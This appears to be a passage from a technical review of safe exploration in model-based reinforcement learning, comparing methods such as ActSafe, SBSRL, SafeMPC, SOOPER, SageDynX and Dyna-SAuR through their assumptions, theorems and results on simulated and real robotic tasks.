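For the regulator cart on a flat floor, the squared distance x² can serve as the Lyapunov function. Suppose that after one earlier push of 0.5, the plausible values of b range from 0.63 to 1.37. With K = 0.618, each step leaves between 15% and 61% of the distance, apart from noise. The function falls for every plausible b, so the controller can certify this policy. With K = 1.5, the cart would overshoot the mark and end up further away than it began if b were 1.37, so the controller can't certify that policy.

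According to As and colleagues, the 2017 method needs a simulator that can produce transitions from any chosen state. A physical machine can't do that, because it has to reach a state before it can try anything there.

### ActSafe's certificate

ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, combines a growing safe set with OPAX's search for information. The problem is a constrained Markov decision process with a cost budget of d. ActSafe assumes known reward and cost functions, so only the dynamics are uncertain. The theory also requires Gaussian noise, a limit on how abruptly the cost and dynamics can change, and dynamics that satisfy the usual GP conditions with a known complexity bound. Someone must also supply a non-empty set of safe policies.

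For each policy π, let P(π) be its expected total cost under the worst plausible model. A new policy π joins the safe set if there is a certified policy π′ with

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

Here D(π, π′) is an upper limit on how much more π could cost than π′. To calculate it, let *gap* be the difference between the two policies' actions at each state that π′ visits. Then D is the expected value, over an episode of T steps, of

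Σ over steps of [min(L_c·gap, 2C) + T·C·min(L_f·gap/s, 1)]

where C is the largest possible cost per step, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and L_c and L_f limit how fast the cost and the dynamics can change. The first term covers the cost of the different action itself. The second covers its consequences, since a different action leads to a different next state, and in the worst case everything after that goes wrong. Noise helps here, because it blurs the outcomes of two similar actions together.

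If the true dynamics are among the plausible models, P(π′) is at least the true cost of π′, and P(π′) + D is at least the true cost of π. So if P(π′) + D is within the budget, the true cost of π is too. The initial policies are safe by assumption, so every policy added later is also safe.

The rule is extremely cautious. For the cart, s is 0.1, and L_f is at least 2 if b can be as high as 2. The second term therefore reaches its maximum as soon as two pushes differ by 0.05, and the rule then accounts for the worst possible future. As and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule is difficult to evaluate when states and actions are continuous.

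### Expansion first, reward later

ActSafe begins with an expansion phase, in which it ignores the task. In each episode it looks for the certified policy, and the plausible model, that together give the largest expected total of

Σ over steps of ‖σ(state, action)‖

The controller chooses the dynamics model optimistically, as in OPAX, but must choose its policy from the pessimistic safe set. It can therefore plan as if the dynamics will lead somewhere informative, while checking that the policy stays within budget under all plausible dynamics.

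As uncertainty falls, the worst-case cost P of each certified policy drops towards its true cost. This leaves more of the budget unused, so neighbouring policies pass the test. After a set number of episodes, ActSafe moves to its second phase and maximises the actual reward within the safe set.

The main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. It also says how long the expansion phase has to be. Suppose someone knew the true dynamics to within a tolerance ε and enlarged the initial safe set H times. ActSafe's final policy comes within ε of the best policy in that enlarged set once the number of episodes n satisfies

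n ≥ constant × γ·β⁴·(H + 1)·T⁶/ε²

where the information gain γ and the error-bar width β both grow with n. Halving ε takes at least four times as many episodes. The dependence on T is much worse. An episode of 1,000 steps, as in some of ActSafe's own tests, makes T⁶ equal to 10¹⁸. The theorem shows that the method gets there eventually, but nobody could plan an experiment around this number.

### What happened in ActSafe's tests

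In their first test of ActSafe, As and colleagues used GP models on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole. The pendulum incurred a safety cost whenever its angular speed exceeded 6, and the total cost allowed was zero. The cart incurred a cost when it moved more than 0.5 from the centre. After ten episodes of exploration, each algorithm used its learned model to plan a swing-up.

ActSafe incurred no safety cost while learning, whereas OPAX and a version of ActSafe that checked the constraint only under the mean model both incurred some. The mean-only version is the more useful comparison because it sought information in the same way as ActSafe and differed only in its pessimism. In exchange for its safety, ActSafe reached a lower final reward than either of the others.

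Even this test didn't use the certificate from the theorem. The researchers simulated each plan many times with randomly sampled model errors, took the run with the highest cost as the worst case, and penalized the plan heavily if that run went over budget. The result supports pessimism as a principle more than it supports the formal guarantee.

The next tests were in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks where a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The controller's only input was camera images, and its policy had about 750,000 parameters. For problems of this size, ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks instead of a GP. To approximate the worst case, it adds a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost, which is Yu and colleagues' penalty applied to cost instead of reward.

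An untrained network can't certify a policy as safe, so every algorithm in the ActSafe experiments first collected 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, during which violations didn't count. Afterwards, ActSafe broke the constraint much less than three competing methods on every task, though one of them, an earlier model-based method called LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward.

ActSafe's safety also depends on its optimiser. It uses a *log barrier*, a penalty that grows without limit as the predicted cost approaches the budget, which keeps the search away from the boundary. When the researchers replaced the barrier with a more common method that adjusts the weight on the constraint during training, ActSafe no longer stayed within budget throughout learning, even with pessimistic cost estimates.

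To test exploration, As and colleagues removed the rewards that had guided the robot towards its goal in Safety Gym. ActSafe did far better than a greedy version on all three tasks and violated the safety constraint only once. They also tried a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards and a penalty for large actions. Greedy exploration failed to find a useful policy. So did uniformly random actions, which didn't produce a good model even though they weren't restricted to safe ones. A method that added an uncertainty bonus to the reward found a useful policy, but ActSafe's was better.

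After a million steps of exploration, ActSafe had succeeded on the same task but OPAX had not. OPAX found an optimal policy after 250,000 more steps. It probably needed more steps because it spent much of its time learning about unsafe states that were irrelevant to the task. Safety constraints can therefore speed up learning when the useful behaviour lies inside them, although this is one result on one task.

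### Checking the constraint on sampled models

Vignola and colleagues object that the guarantees of methods such as ActSafe are proved for a worst-case search that nobody can carry out, and that these methods use a heuristic instead. Their own algorithm, SBSRL (sampling-based safe reinforcement learning), replaces the infinite set of plausible models with a finite sample and requires the policy to be safe under every model in the sample.

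Before learning starts, SBSRL draws M complete functions from the GP prior. If M is large enough, at least one of them is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. After each episode, the algorithm clips every sampled function so that it stays inside the latest error bars. If the error bars are valid, clipping can only bring the functions closer to the truth. The constraint is

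expected cost under model m ≤ d − Δ, for all m from 1 to M

The margin Δ allows for the remaining distance between the closest sample and the real system. With d_x state variables and noise s, Δ = ζ·√d_x·T²·C/s. The policy has to be safe under every sample, so it does not matter which one is closest.

The number of samples that guarantees a close one, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp(−d_x·(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

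where B is the complexity bound and φ(ζ) measures how rarely a random draw stays within ζ of its mean. Take one-push episodes of the cart, a cost of 1 for hitting the wall, and a budget that allows a 2% chance of doing so. To keep the margin down to one percentage point, ζ has to be 0.001. With δ = 0.05 and b somewhere between 0 and 2, the formula gives about 14,000 samples. A second state variable with an unknown of its own would raise this to about 64 million for the same ζ.

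SBSRL's GP experiments used 30 samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative and report that far fewer samples than it requires were enough in practice, but this means their experiments don't have the guarantee either. Most of the experiments also drew a new model error at every simulated step instead of following one sampled function throughout, which is faster but falls outside the theory. Independent errors can partly cancel over an episode, whereas a real modelling mistake persists. A separate comparison found no violations when the functions were sampled from the prior, as the theory prescribes, and small violations on the cart-pole task when they were sampled from the updated model.

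### Exploring only when the greedy policy teaches too little

ActSafe has to decide in advance how long to explore, and it earns reward in the meantime only by accident. A bonus for uncertainty avoids the separate phase, but somebody has to tune its weight. SBSRL makes information a constraint instead. In each episode, it maximises the expected reward under the mean model, subject to the safety constraints and to

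expected total uncertainty along the path ≥ threshold

If the best policy for the task already meets the threshold, the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise, the controller loses only as much reward as meeting the threshold requires.

Suppose the cart must move 0.3 metres and the threshold is 0.1. The uncertainty of a push u is σ_b·u. For simplicity, suppose also that the controller certifies pushes with the earlier two-standard-deviation rule and that its estimate of b stays at 1.

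- In the first episode, the greedy push of 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.15, so the controller simply does its task. The precision of b rises from 4 to 13.
- In the second, the greedy push has an uncertainty of only 0.08. The controller pushes with 0.36 instead, and the precision doubles to 26.
- In the third, it needs a push of 0.51, which is still below the certified limit of 0.57. The precision doubles again, to 52.
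- In the fourth, it would need a push of 0.72, but the limit is 0.63. No certified push is informative enough, so exploration ends and the controller goes back to 0.3 for good.

Finally, SBSRL stops when no policy can satisfy both constraints. By then, the model must already predict every certified policy fairly accurately, and the remaining uncertainty is too small to matter much. ActSafe, by comparison, would have used pushes of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.62 in the first three episodes, none of them close to the target.

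Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy SBSRL runs, including the one it returns, keeps its expected cost within budget. The proof needs a starting policy that is safe, with some margin, under every model the prior allows. A second theorem shows that exploration stops after a number of episodes that grows roughly as γ³/ε², and that the final policy is then within ε of the best one in a certain part of the true safe set. This second result holds only if the threshold follows a formula from the theory, but in the experiments the researchers tuned the threshold and kept it constant. A very high threshold ended exploration too early, and a very low one slowed learning.

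On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL achieved nearly optimal performance and stayed within the safety limits in every episode. A version that checked only the mean model violated the limits on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before turning to the task. The experiments used five random seeds. The information constraint made little difference in the first episode because the greedy policy was already informative enough.

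### The race-car test

Vignola and colleagues also ran SBSRL on a remote-controlled race car, which had to drive to a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The controller chose an action 60 times a second. Because of delays in the motors and the motion-capture system, the latest measurement didn't fully describe the car's state, so the controller also used a short history of measurements and actions. This brought its input to 45 numbers, so the team replaced the sampled GP functions with five neural networks.

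The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. The researchers first recorded 25,000 transitions on the real car under a safe but mediocre policy, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second. They trained the model on these recordings and then let SBSRL learn on the car for 75 episodes. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

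SBSRL improved on the reward of the initial policy and kept the reported cost within budget throughout. Starting from identical models, the same algorithm incurred higher costs when it checked only the average prediction of its networks. This is encouraging evidence that pessimism helps on a real machine. But three seeds are too few to learn much about rare accidents, and Vignola and colleagues state that the neural-network version doesn't inherit the GP theorems. Nothing guarantees that any of the five networks is close to the truth.

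The neural-network version was run 25 times on each of five simulated tasks. It stayed within budget in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER, the competing safe method from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. These runs also started from data recorded by a policy that was allowed to be unsafe.

### Safe policies that the search cannot reach

The guarantees of SafeOpt, ActSafe and SBSRL cover only safe policies that the controller can reach from its starting point through other safe policies.

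For SafeOpt, this follows from the expansion rule. If the error bars are valid, the lower bound l(a) is at most the true margin at a. The margin is zero at the edge of the safe region and changes at a rate of at most L, so the rule can certify settings up to the edge but never beyond it. If a band of unsafe settings separates two safe regions, SafeOpt stays in the one where it started, though the best policy could be in the other. Baumann and colleagues mention that such separate regions occur even when the policy is a set of parameters for a linear system.

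SBSRL's proof explicitly uses a path of safe policies. Suppose exploration has ended, the controller hasn't certified some truly safe policy, and a continuous path of safe policies connects the starting policy to it. Somewhere along the path, a certified policy lies next to an uncertified one. Under the stopping rule, the model predicts the certified policy accurately. Because the two policies are nearly identical, the model must also predict the uncertified one accurately, so the controller would have certified it. This contradiction shows that the controller has certified every policy on the path. The argument doesn't apply if no such path exists.

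The path also has to keep some distance from unsafe regions, to allow for model error and the finite number of samples. This margin can close a narrow passage between two safe regions. More data and more samples shrink the margin and may reopen the passage.

A learned dynamics model can sometimes get across a gap anyway. Replace the cart's wall with a level crossing, with rails between 1 and 1.2 metres away. The cart may roll over the rails but mustn't stop on them, and its motor can now push harder than before. If b is 1, pushes up to 0.8 are safe, and so are pushes of 1.4 or more, with the usual allowance for noise. SafeOpt would never try the harder pushes. But after the four certified pushes in the table, σ_b is 0.087, so a push of 1.7 would move the cart at least

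1.7 × (1 − 2 × 0.087) − 0.2 = 1.20 metres

even with b two standard deviations below its estimate. The controller can certify this push without trying anything in between.

This works because every push depends on b. With a squared-exponential kernel, exploration could not reach the far side of the crossing. SBSRL and the practical version of ActSafe test policies directly against their models, so they could in principle certify a policy in a separate region, though their theorems don't guarantee this.

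Brogat-Motte and colleagues provide some evidence of how restrictive a safe starting region can be. Their method always tries the most uncertain control it has certified as safe, and stops when that uncertainty is low. They tested it on a simulated vehicle moving in two dimensions, with turbulence in one area. Each control had to keep the vehicle inside a boundary and bring it back near the start, both with at least a chosen probability. After 1,000 rounds, they measured how well the method predicted the safety of controls across the whole range.

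When the required probability of safety was 90%, the mean squared error was 0.70. It fell to 0.52 at 70%, to 0.37 at 50%, and to 0.002 with no requirement. The comparison is a little unfair, because a controller doesn't need good predictions for controls it will never use. But the method's estimated probability of safety drops towards zero far from its data, and an error as large as 0.70 suggests that many of the untried controls were actually quite safe. Brogat-Motte's team observed that exploration slowed near the safety threshold and could stop within the connected region around the first safe control.

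Baumann and colleagues attribute SafeOpt's version of the problem to an assumption that the controller can't intervene once a trial has started, though on a robot it usually can. Their algorithm, GoSafe, first explores as SafeOpt does, while also learning the states from which its certified policies can keep the robot safe. It then tries policies anywhere in the search space, including uncertified ones. If the robot approaches the edge of the states from which it can recover, GoSafe interrupts the trial and switches to a certified policy. A trial that ends without an interruption can reveal a new safe region, which GoSafe then explores in the same way. Under suitable conditions, GoSafe finds the best safe policy overall, with a high probability of avoiding failures during the search.

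## Backup policies and safe learning without resets

GoSafe can try an uncertified policy because it can interrupt the trial. Other methods rely entirely on interruption for safety. They let the learner take any action, as long as a known safe policy, the *backup policy*, could still take over afterwards. The controller then has to certify only its next action and a way back to safety, whereas ActSafe and SBSRL have to certify a complete policy before the episode starts.

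The cart's single push leaves no time to intervene, so give the cart momentum and a brake. It starts at rest, 1 metre from the wall. A push of u now changes its speed by b·u metres per second, and b is again somewhere between 0 and 2. The controller acts every half second, and the brake takes 1 metre per second off the speed each second. If the controller pushes the cart to speed v, lets it roll for half a second and then brakes, the cart covers

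0.5v + v²/2

metres before it stops. That is at most 1 metre as long as v is at most 1. In the worst case b is 2, so the controller can allow any push up to 0.5 (ignoring noise).

The speed the controller can allow next depends on how the cart responds. If b is 2, the cart is now moving at 1 metre per second with 0.5 metres left, which is exactly its braking distance, so the controller has to brake at once. If b is 1, the cart is moving at 0.5 metres per second with 0.75 metres left, and the controller can let it speed up to 0.82 metres per second before the next check. A controller that had to fix all its pushes in advance could not have allowed a second push, because b might have been 2.

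### Planning a way back

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) presents SafeMPC, a controller for systems with learned dynamics. An engineer supplies a rough prior model, a safe region, and a backup controller that keeps the system inside that region once it is there. For a self-driving car, the backup could be a simple controller that holds the car near the centre of its lane at low speed. This might not be very safe on a busy motorway, so the region needs to be chosen carefully. A Gaussian process then learns the error in the prior model, under the usual assumption that the error's complexity is bounded.

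SafeMPC aims for a stricter safety guarantee than a bound on expected cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the state and action must stay within their limits at every step for as long as the system runs.

To plan, SafeMPC needs to know where a sequence of actions could take the system under every plausible model. The exact set of reachable states has a complicated shape, so SafeMPC encloses it in an ellipsoid. At each predicted step, it moves the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the model. It then enlarges the result to cover everything the approximation could have missed. If the farthest point of the ellipsoid is a distance l from its centre, the allowance for each state variable is

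β·σ + (M/2)·l² + L·l

The first term is the GP's error bar at the centre. The second covers curvature in the prior model, where M limits how fast the model's slope can change. The third covers how much the learned part of the dynamics may differ between the centre and the edge, where L limits how fast that part can vary.

Repeating this step gives a chain of ellipsoids. A plan counts as safe if every ellipsoid lies within the constraints and the last one lies inside the safe region.

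The ellipsoids can grow quickly. For example, in a system with one state variable and a linear prior model that passes errors on unchanged, if L is 0.2 and β·σ is 0.05, each step multiplies the radius by 1.2 and adds 0.05. The radius is 0.37 after five steps and 1.30 after ten. Once an ellipsoid is too big to fit inside the safe region, the plan fails the test, even if it is actually safe. This limits how far the system can go from the safe region while the model is poor.

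Koller's team used SafeMPC to explore the dynamics of a simulated inverted pendulum. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) extended this work in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, adding a task in which the controller had to learn to control a cart-pole system under safety constraints.

### Filtering the learner's actions

SafeMPC does all the planning itself, whereas a *safety filter* lets any learning algorithm choose the action and changes it only when necessary. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) compare their filter to a driver assistance system that can overrule a student driver.

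At every step, the filter receives a proposed action and searches for a plan of N actions that

- keeps the predicted states and actions within their limits,
- ends in a safe region where a backup controller can take over, and
- starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one.

The filter then applies the first action of the plan. If the learner's proposal is safe, it is already the closest safe action, so the filter leaves it unchanged. If the learner proposes a push of 0.8 for the rolling cart at the start, the filter reduces it to 0.5.

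When the search finds no plan, the filter follows the rest of the last plan it found, which still leads to the safe region. If that plan runs out, the backup controller takes over. A failed search is therefore harmless as long as the model's error bounds hold.

The simplest version assumes that the model is exact in one part of the state space and keeps the system there. The full version allows cautious visits to less certain areas. It surrounds the planned path with a tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability, and tightens the limits on the planned path to leave room for the tube. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting the top. They started with only a little data from near the hanging position.

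They also argue that keeping a system safe is generally easier than controlling it well, which is a good reason to separate the two jobs. The filter can stay in place when the task or the learning algorithm changes.

However, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution. Solving it steers the system back towards states where the original filter works, although the system may break a constraint before it gets there.

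### How a filter can block useful data

A filter makes the smallest change that restores safety, so the filtered action may be a poor experiment. Suppose the learner proposes a push of 1 towards the wall to find out how strongly the rolling cart responds, and the filter reduces it to 0.5. If the speed measurements have the cart's usual noise of 0.1, this push adds 25 to the precision of b. A push of −1, away from the wall, would have added 100 and been safe on a clear floor. The filter chooses 0.5 because it is closer to the proposed push.

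The loss is greater when the filter blocks a whole region. If the filter keeps the system where the model is already exact, the controller never collects data anywhere else, and the permitted region never grows. Each time the learner proposes the same forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the same substitute.

A filter can therefore invalidate the theoretical guarantees of the learner it protects. H-UCRL's regret bound, for example, depends on running its optimistic policies and observing where they fall short. If a filter replaces the actions, the controller may never make those observations. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that algorithms usually lose their optimality and regret guarantees when a safety filter is added. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* makes the same criticism of earlier backup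 methods. To address this, both papers include the backup in the learner's planning.

### SOOPER: planning around the backup

SOOPER, the algorithm from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, works in a constrained Markov decision process with a cost budget d. It starts with a conservative backup policy, which engineers can train in a simulator or from recorded data. The backup must stay within the budget under every initially plausible model. From every state, it must also incur no more cost than the best policy would. This second condition is demanding because the learner may switch to the backup in states the backup would never have reached by itself.

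Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

cost so far + ρᵗ·Q(state, action) < d

where ρ is the discount factor and t is the number of steps taken. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes this action and the backup controls the system from then on. If the inequality holds, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup acts.

Suppose a car has a budget of 10 and has already incurred a cost of 4. The learner proposes a tight turn past an obstacle. The model predicts a further cost of 3, and SOOPER adds 4 for uncertainty. Ignoring the discount, the total is 11, so the backup policy takes over and drives the long way round. After more driving, the amount added for uncertainty on the same turn might fall to 1. The total would then be 8, and the learner could make the turn.

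The safety proof follows from the rule. If an action passes the check, the expected total cost stays within budget even if the backup takes over immediately afterwards, and the backup does take over if the next check fails. By the theorem, if the model is calibrated and the GP assumptions hold, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

Finding the true worst case over all plausible models is again too hard, so SOOPER simulates the backup with the mean model and adds λ·‖σ‖ to the cost of every step, just as MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward. The λ in the theorem is very large. With one state variable, noise of 0.1, β = 2, ρ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, it is about 4,000. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 4 to the cost of each step, and the backup's estimated cost would exceed the limit until the model was almost perfect.

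The learner practises in the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the backup would step in on the real system, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the backup would earn from there. For example, if a route earns 3 points before the backup steps in and the backup is estimated to earn 4 more, the route is worth 7. A route that earns 9 points without triggering the backup is worth more, so training favours it. Because the episode ends when the backup would step in, SOOPER can use standard reinforcement learning with no cost constraint.

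SOOPER also adds two uncertainty bonuses to the simulated reward. One encourages ordinary exploration and shrinks over the episode as ρᵗ, as the reward does. The other encourages the learner to enlarge the set of safe policies and shrinks more slowly, as √(ρᵗ). With ρ = 0.99, the factors at step 200 are 0.13 and 0.37. The second bonus serves the same purpose as ActSafe's separate expansion phase.

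The researchers prove that regret over N episodes is at most proportional to

γ^(7/2)·√N

where γ is the largest possible information gain, evaluated at N·log N. The proof splits the regret into two parts. The first is the ordinary cost of learning in the problem with early endings. The second is the reward lost when the backup interrupts a policy that was actually safe, and it shrinks as the model improves. Unlike ActSafe's theorem, which concerns only the final policy, this one limits the losses during learning as well. The power of 7/2 matters, though. The bound grows more slowly than N only if γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which holds for very smooth dynamics but can fail for rougher ones.

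### SOOPER's benchmark and race-car results

In the main benchmark, the researchers trained backup policies under altered dynamics and continued learning under the true ones. They used five simulated tasks and five random seeds per experiment, and averaged costs and rewards over batches of 128 runs. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout learning on all five tasks. It also matched or beat every competing method that stayed within budget. The competing methods included SAILR, an earlier method that also ends episodes when its backup policy takes over.

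In a further simulated test, the team trained a backup policy on 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task. SOOPER improved on this policy, stayed within budget, and outperformed all the other methods. In another simulation, the controller had to swing up a pole using only small greyscale images, and it reached nearly optimal performance within the budget.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car on a task very similar to SBSRL's. The backup came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five seeds, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the backup's reward and satisfied the cost constraint throughout learning. This is good evidence that a controller can improve on its backup without abandoning it. However, as in the other experiments, an ensemble of neural networks replaced the GP, so the theorem applies only if the ensemble's error bars are calibrated.

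SOOPER also needs a reset after each episode, and the researchers describe learning from a single run without resets as an open problem for their approach.

### Learning from one continuous run

Prajapat and colleagues address learning without resets. Their constraints apply at every step, and they assume that the noise has a known maximum. The system starts in a safe region where a known policy can keep it indefinitely. Instead of relying on resets, the controller must be able to drive the system from any state in this region to any other within a fixed time, without leaving the region.

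The controller considers only policies that satisfy the constraints under every plausible model and end in the safe region. Among these, it looks for one that would visit a highly uncertain state under *at least one* plausible model. It runs that policy, updates the model and searches again from the system's current state.

Prajapat's team shows that a controller can learn even when it misses the uncertain state it was aiming for, as it may do while it is still learning its model. Suppose the controller plans to move the cart to an untested patch of carpet, assuming that b is 1.37. If the cart gets there, it collects data about the carpet. If it stops well short, b must be lower than 1.37.

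The general argument compares the planned path with the actual one. Suppose the model was accurate to within a tolerance ε_c at every state the system visited. After h steps, the two paths can then differ by at most

(ε_c + largest noise)·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

where L limits how much one step can magnify a difference in state. If the gap is larger than this, the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the actual path, and the controller now has a measurement from there. If the gap is smaller, the system passed close to the intended state. Uncertainty changes only gradually from one state to the next, so the system has visited an uncertain state in this case as well.

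For this to work, the target has to be uncertain enough that nearby states also qualify. The required threshold is

ε_d = ε_c + L_w·(ε_c + largest noise)·Σ over k from 0 to H − 1 of (L + L_w)ᵏ

where H is the planning horizon and L_w limits how fast the uncertainty can change. If L is 1, L_w is 0.1, and both ε_c and the largest noise are 0.01, the threshold is 0.04 for a 10-step plan but 2.3 for a 50-step plan. With long plans, the guarantee can therefore leave a lot of uncertainty in place.

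Each round yields at least one informative measurement, and a GP can only supply a limited number of those before its uncertainty falls below the tolerance. The search therefore ends after at most about

β²·γ·C/ε_c²

rounds, where C depends on the horizon and the noise. For 20-step plans with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.1, C/ε_c² is about 2,100. Even if β were only 2 and γ only 10, the limit would be about 84,000 rounds.

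With probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies its constraints at all times, both during and after exploration. By the end of exploration, the controller can certify essentially every policy that satisfies the constraints with a small margin and is connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies. As with SafeOpt and SBSRL, the controller isn't guaranteed to certify policies in safe regions disconnected from the starting set.

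### Exploring only until the answer is good enough

For machines with a single task, Prajapat's team developed SageDynX, which calculates two values before each round. The optimistic value is the highest reward that any plan could earn under any plausible model. The pessimistic value is a reward that the best certified plan is guaranteed to earn. If the two values are 100 and 97 and a gap of 5 is acceptable, exploration can stop, even if the controller knows little about the rest of the system.

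Otherwise, SageDynX looks for informative measurements, preferably near the optimistic plan. As soon as it has one, it updates the model and plans again from its current state. Every plan includes a route back to the safe region, but the system rarely has to take it. For example, a drone can keep flying its course as long as it could still return to a safe hover.

The final policy is nearly optimal, provided the model is already accurate inside the safe region. The theorem covers only rewards over a finite horizon, and if L is above 1, the bounds grow exponentially with the length of that horizon.

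The experiments used simulations of a car and a drone based on published equations of motion. The car had to follow a reference path within the edges of a track, and the drone had to fly a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances. Each experiment used ten random seeds and compared SageDynX with two other controllers. One never updated its model, and the other explored before starting the task, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car.

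In both tests, SageDynX's total regret was about a tenth of the other two methods'. It first deviated from the ideal path to gather data, then moved close to it. Planning was fast enough for real-time use, at about 32 milliseconds per control sequence for the car. As in SBSRL, the program checked safety on a finite sample of models.

### How many measurements any method needs

Prajapat's team also proves a lower bound on the number of measurements needed. They use a simple special case in which the next state depends only on the action and the reward is the next state. Learning to act well then means finding the highest point of an unknown function from noisy measurements, and earlier work had already established how hard that is.

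For dynamics that fit a squared-exponential kernel, an algorithm that gets within ε of the best performance needs at least on the order of

(s²/ε²)·(ln(B/ε))^(n/2)

measurements, where n is the number of state variables, s measures the noise and B is the complexity bound. Halving the error takes at least four times as many measurements. Better exploration can't get around this, because the bound applies to every algorithm.

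SageDynX needs at most on the order of (1/ε²)·(ln(1/ε))^(2n) measurements. The dependence on 1/ε² matches the lower bound, so Prajapat's team describes the method as close to optimal for this kernel. But with four state variables, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 21 in the lower bound and about 200,000 in the upper bound, which leaves plenty of room for better algorithms or proofs.

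Rougher dynamics are harder to learn. For Matérn kernels, which allow less smooth functions, the logarithmic factor is replaced by (B/ε)^(n/ν), where ν measures smoothness. With ν = 2.5 and the same numbers as before, this factor is about 1,600. The gap between the two bounds is also wider for these kernels.

### A safety filter learned inside the model

The methods so far rely on a safe region or backup policy that somebody has to provide, which can be very difficult for a walking robot with dozens of moving parts. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains the filter itself by reinforcement learning. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, needs only a definition of failure and some initial data.

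Defining failure is usually easy, but recognising when it has become unavoidable is hard. For instance, a walking robot has failed if its torso drops below a certain height. But if a robot with a maximum height limit jumps too hard, nothing it does in the air will keep it below the limit, so the filter has to intervene before the jump.

Dyna-SAuR learns to do this in simulated rollouts, using the probabilistic ensemble and the uncertainty thresholds of Frauenknecht's earlier work. The filter earns 1 point for each step in which the simulated system is safe and the model is certain. A rollout ends with a large penalty if the system fails or enters a region where the model is too uncertain. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rollout scores 100 if it never fails, about zero if it fails after 69 steps, and −100 if it fails immediately.

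For each state, the filter sets a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted action. If a motor force can range from −1 to 1 and the filter permits only forces of at least 0.5, a proposal of 0.2 becomes 0.5. A small penalty helps keep the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary. Without it, the filter still worked on the cart-pole task, but the controller earned less reward.

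Once the filter is ready, the learner trains with it in the model and on the real task. It receives a small penalty whenever the filter changes its action. The new data enlarge the region where model uncertainty is low, so the next filter can be less restrictive. This loop avoids the permanent block that a fixed filter can create.

Eisele's team tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole while driving to a goal near the end of its track, and Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per seed. In the second, a walking robot with 17 state variables and 6 motors had to move forward without falling, leaning too far or jumping too high. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of the three comparison methods.

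It achieved higher reward on the cart-pole task than the other safe-learning methods, and on the walker it roughly matched the better of them. The same model-based learner without a filter achieved higher reward on both tasks but failed far more often. Reward on the walker also stopped improving early, and Eisele's team concludes that the region where the model is certain is hard to expand with many state variables.

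The failure counts exclude failures during initial data collection. Dyna-SAuR started with 30,000 steps on the cart-pole task and 4 million on the walker, all collected without safety constraints. The competing methods had equally long initial phases that were also not counted, so the comparison is fair, but counting these phases would raise the total number of failures. During this phase, a stabilising controller ran with added noise, and every second action was replaced with a random one. At 50 steps per second, collecting 4 million steps would take a real robot 22 hours, with half its actions chosen at random. Records from an existing safe controller could replace these data if they cover enough different actions.

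Dyna-SAuR also has no formal safety guarantee. The filter protects the real system only if the model is accurate wherever its estimated uncertainty is low. Eisele's team checked this for the first five models from one cart-pole run. Every tested prediction in the low-uncertainty region had an error below 0.01, and predictions were also accurate well beyond it. These results are reassuring, but they cover only one-step predictions on the easier of the two tasks.

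### How the methods compare

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Needs resets? | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMPC (Koller and colleagues) | Prior model, complexity bound, safe region with a backup controller | Constraints hold at every step with high probability | No | Simulated pendulum; cart-pole task |
| Predictive safety filter (Wabersich and Zeilinger) | Probabilistic model, safe region with a backup controller | Constraints hold at every step with a chosen probability; nothing about performance | No | Simulated pendulum |
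| SOOPER (*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*) | Calibrated model, backup policy that is safe enough from every state | Expected cost stays within budget in every episode; bounded regret | Yes | Simulated benchmarks; real race car |
| SageDynX (Prajapat and colleagues) | Complexity bound, bounded noise, safe region where the model is already accurate | Constraints hold at every step with high probability; nearly optimal over a finite horizon after finite time | No | Simulated car and drone |
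| Dyna-SAuR (Eisele and colleagues) | Definition of failure, large initial data set | No formal guarantee | Yes | Simulated cart-pole and walker |

In these papers, the methods that guarantee safety at every step have no hardware results. SOOPER has been tested on hardware, but its guarantee limits only the average cost. Limiting the average is reasonable for a model car that bumps into tyres, but much less reasonable for a full-sized car.

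## The case for learning in simulation or asking for help first

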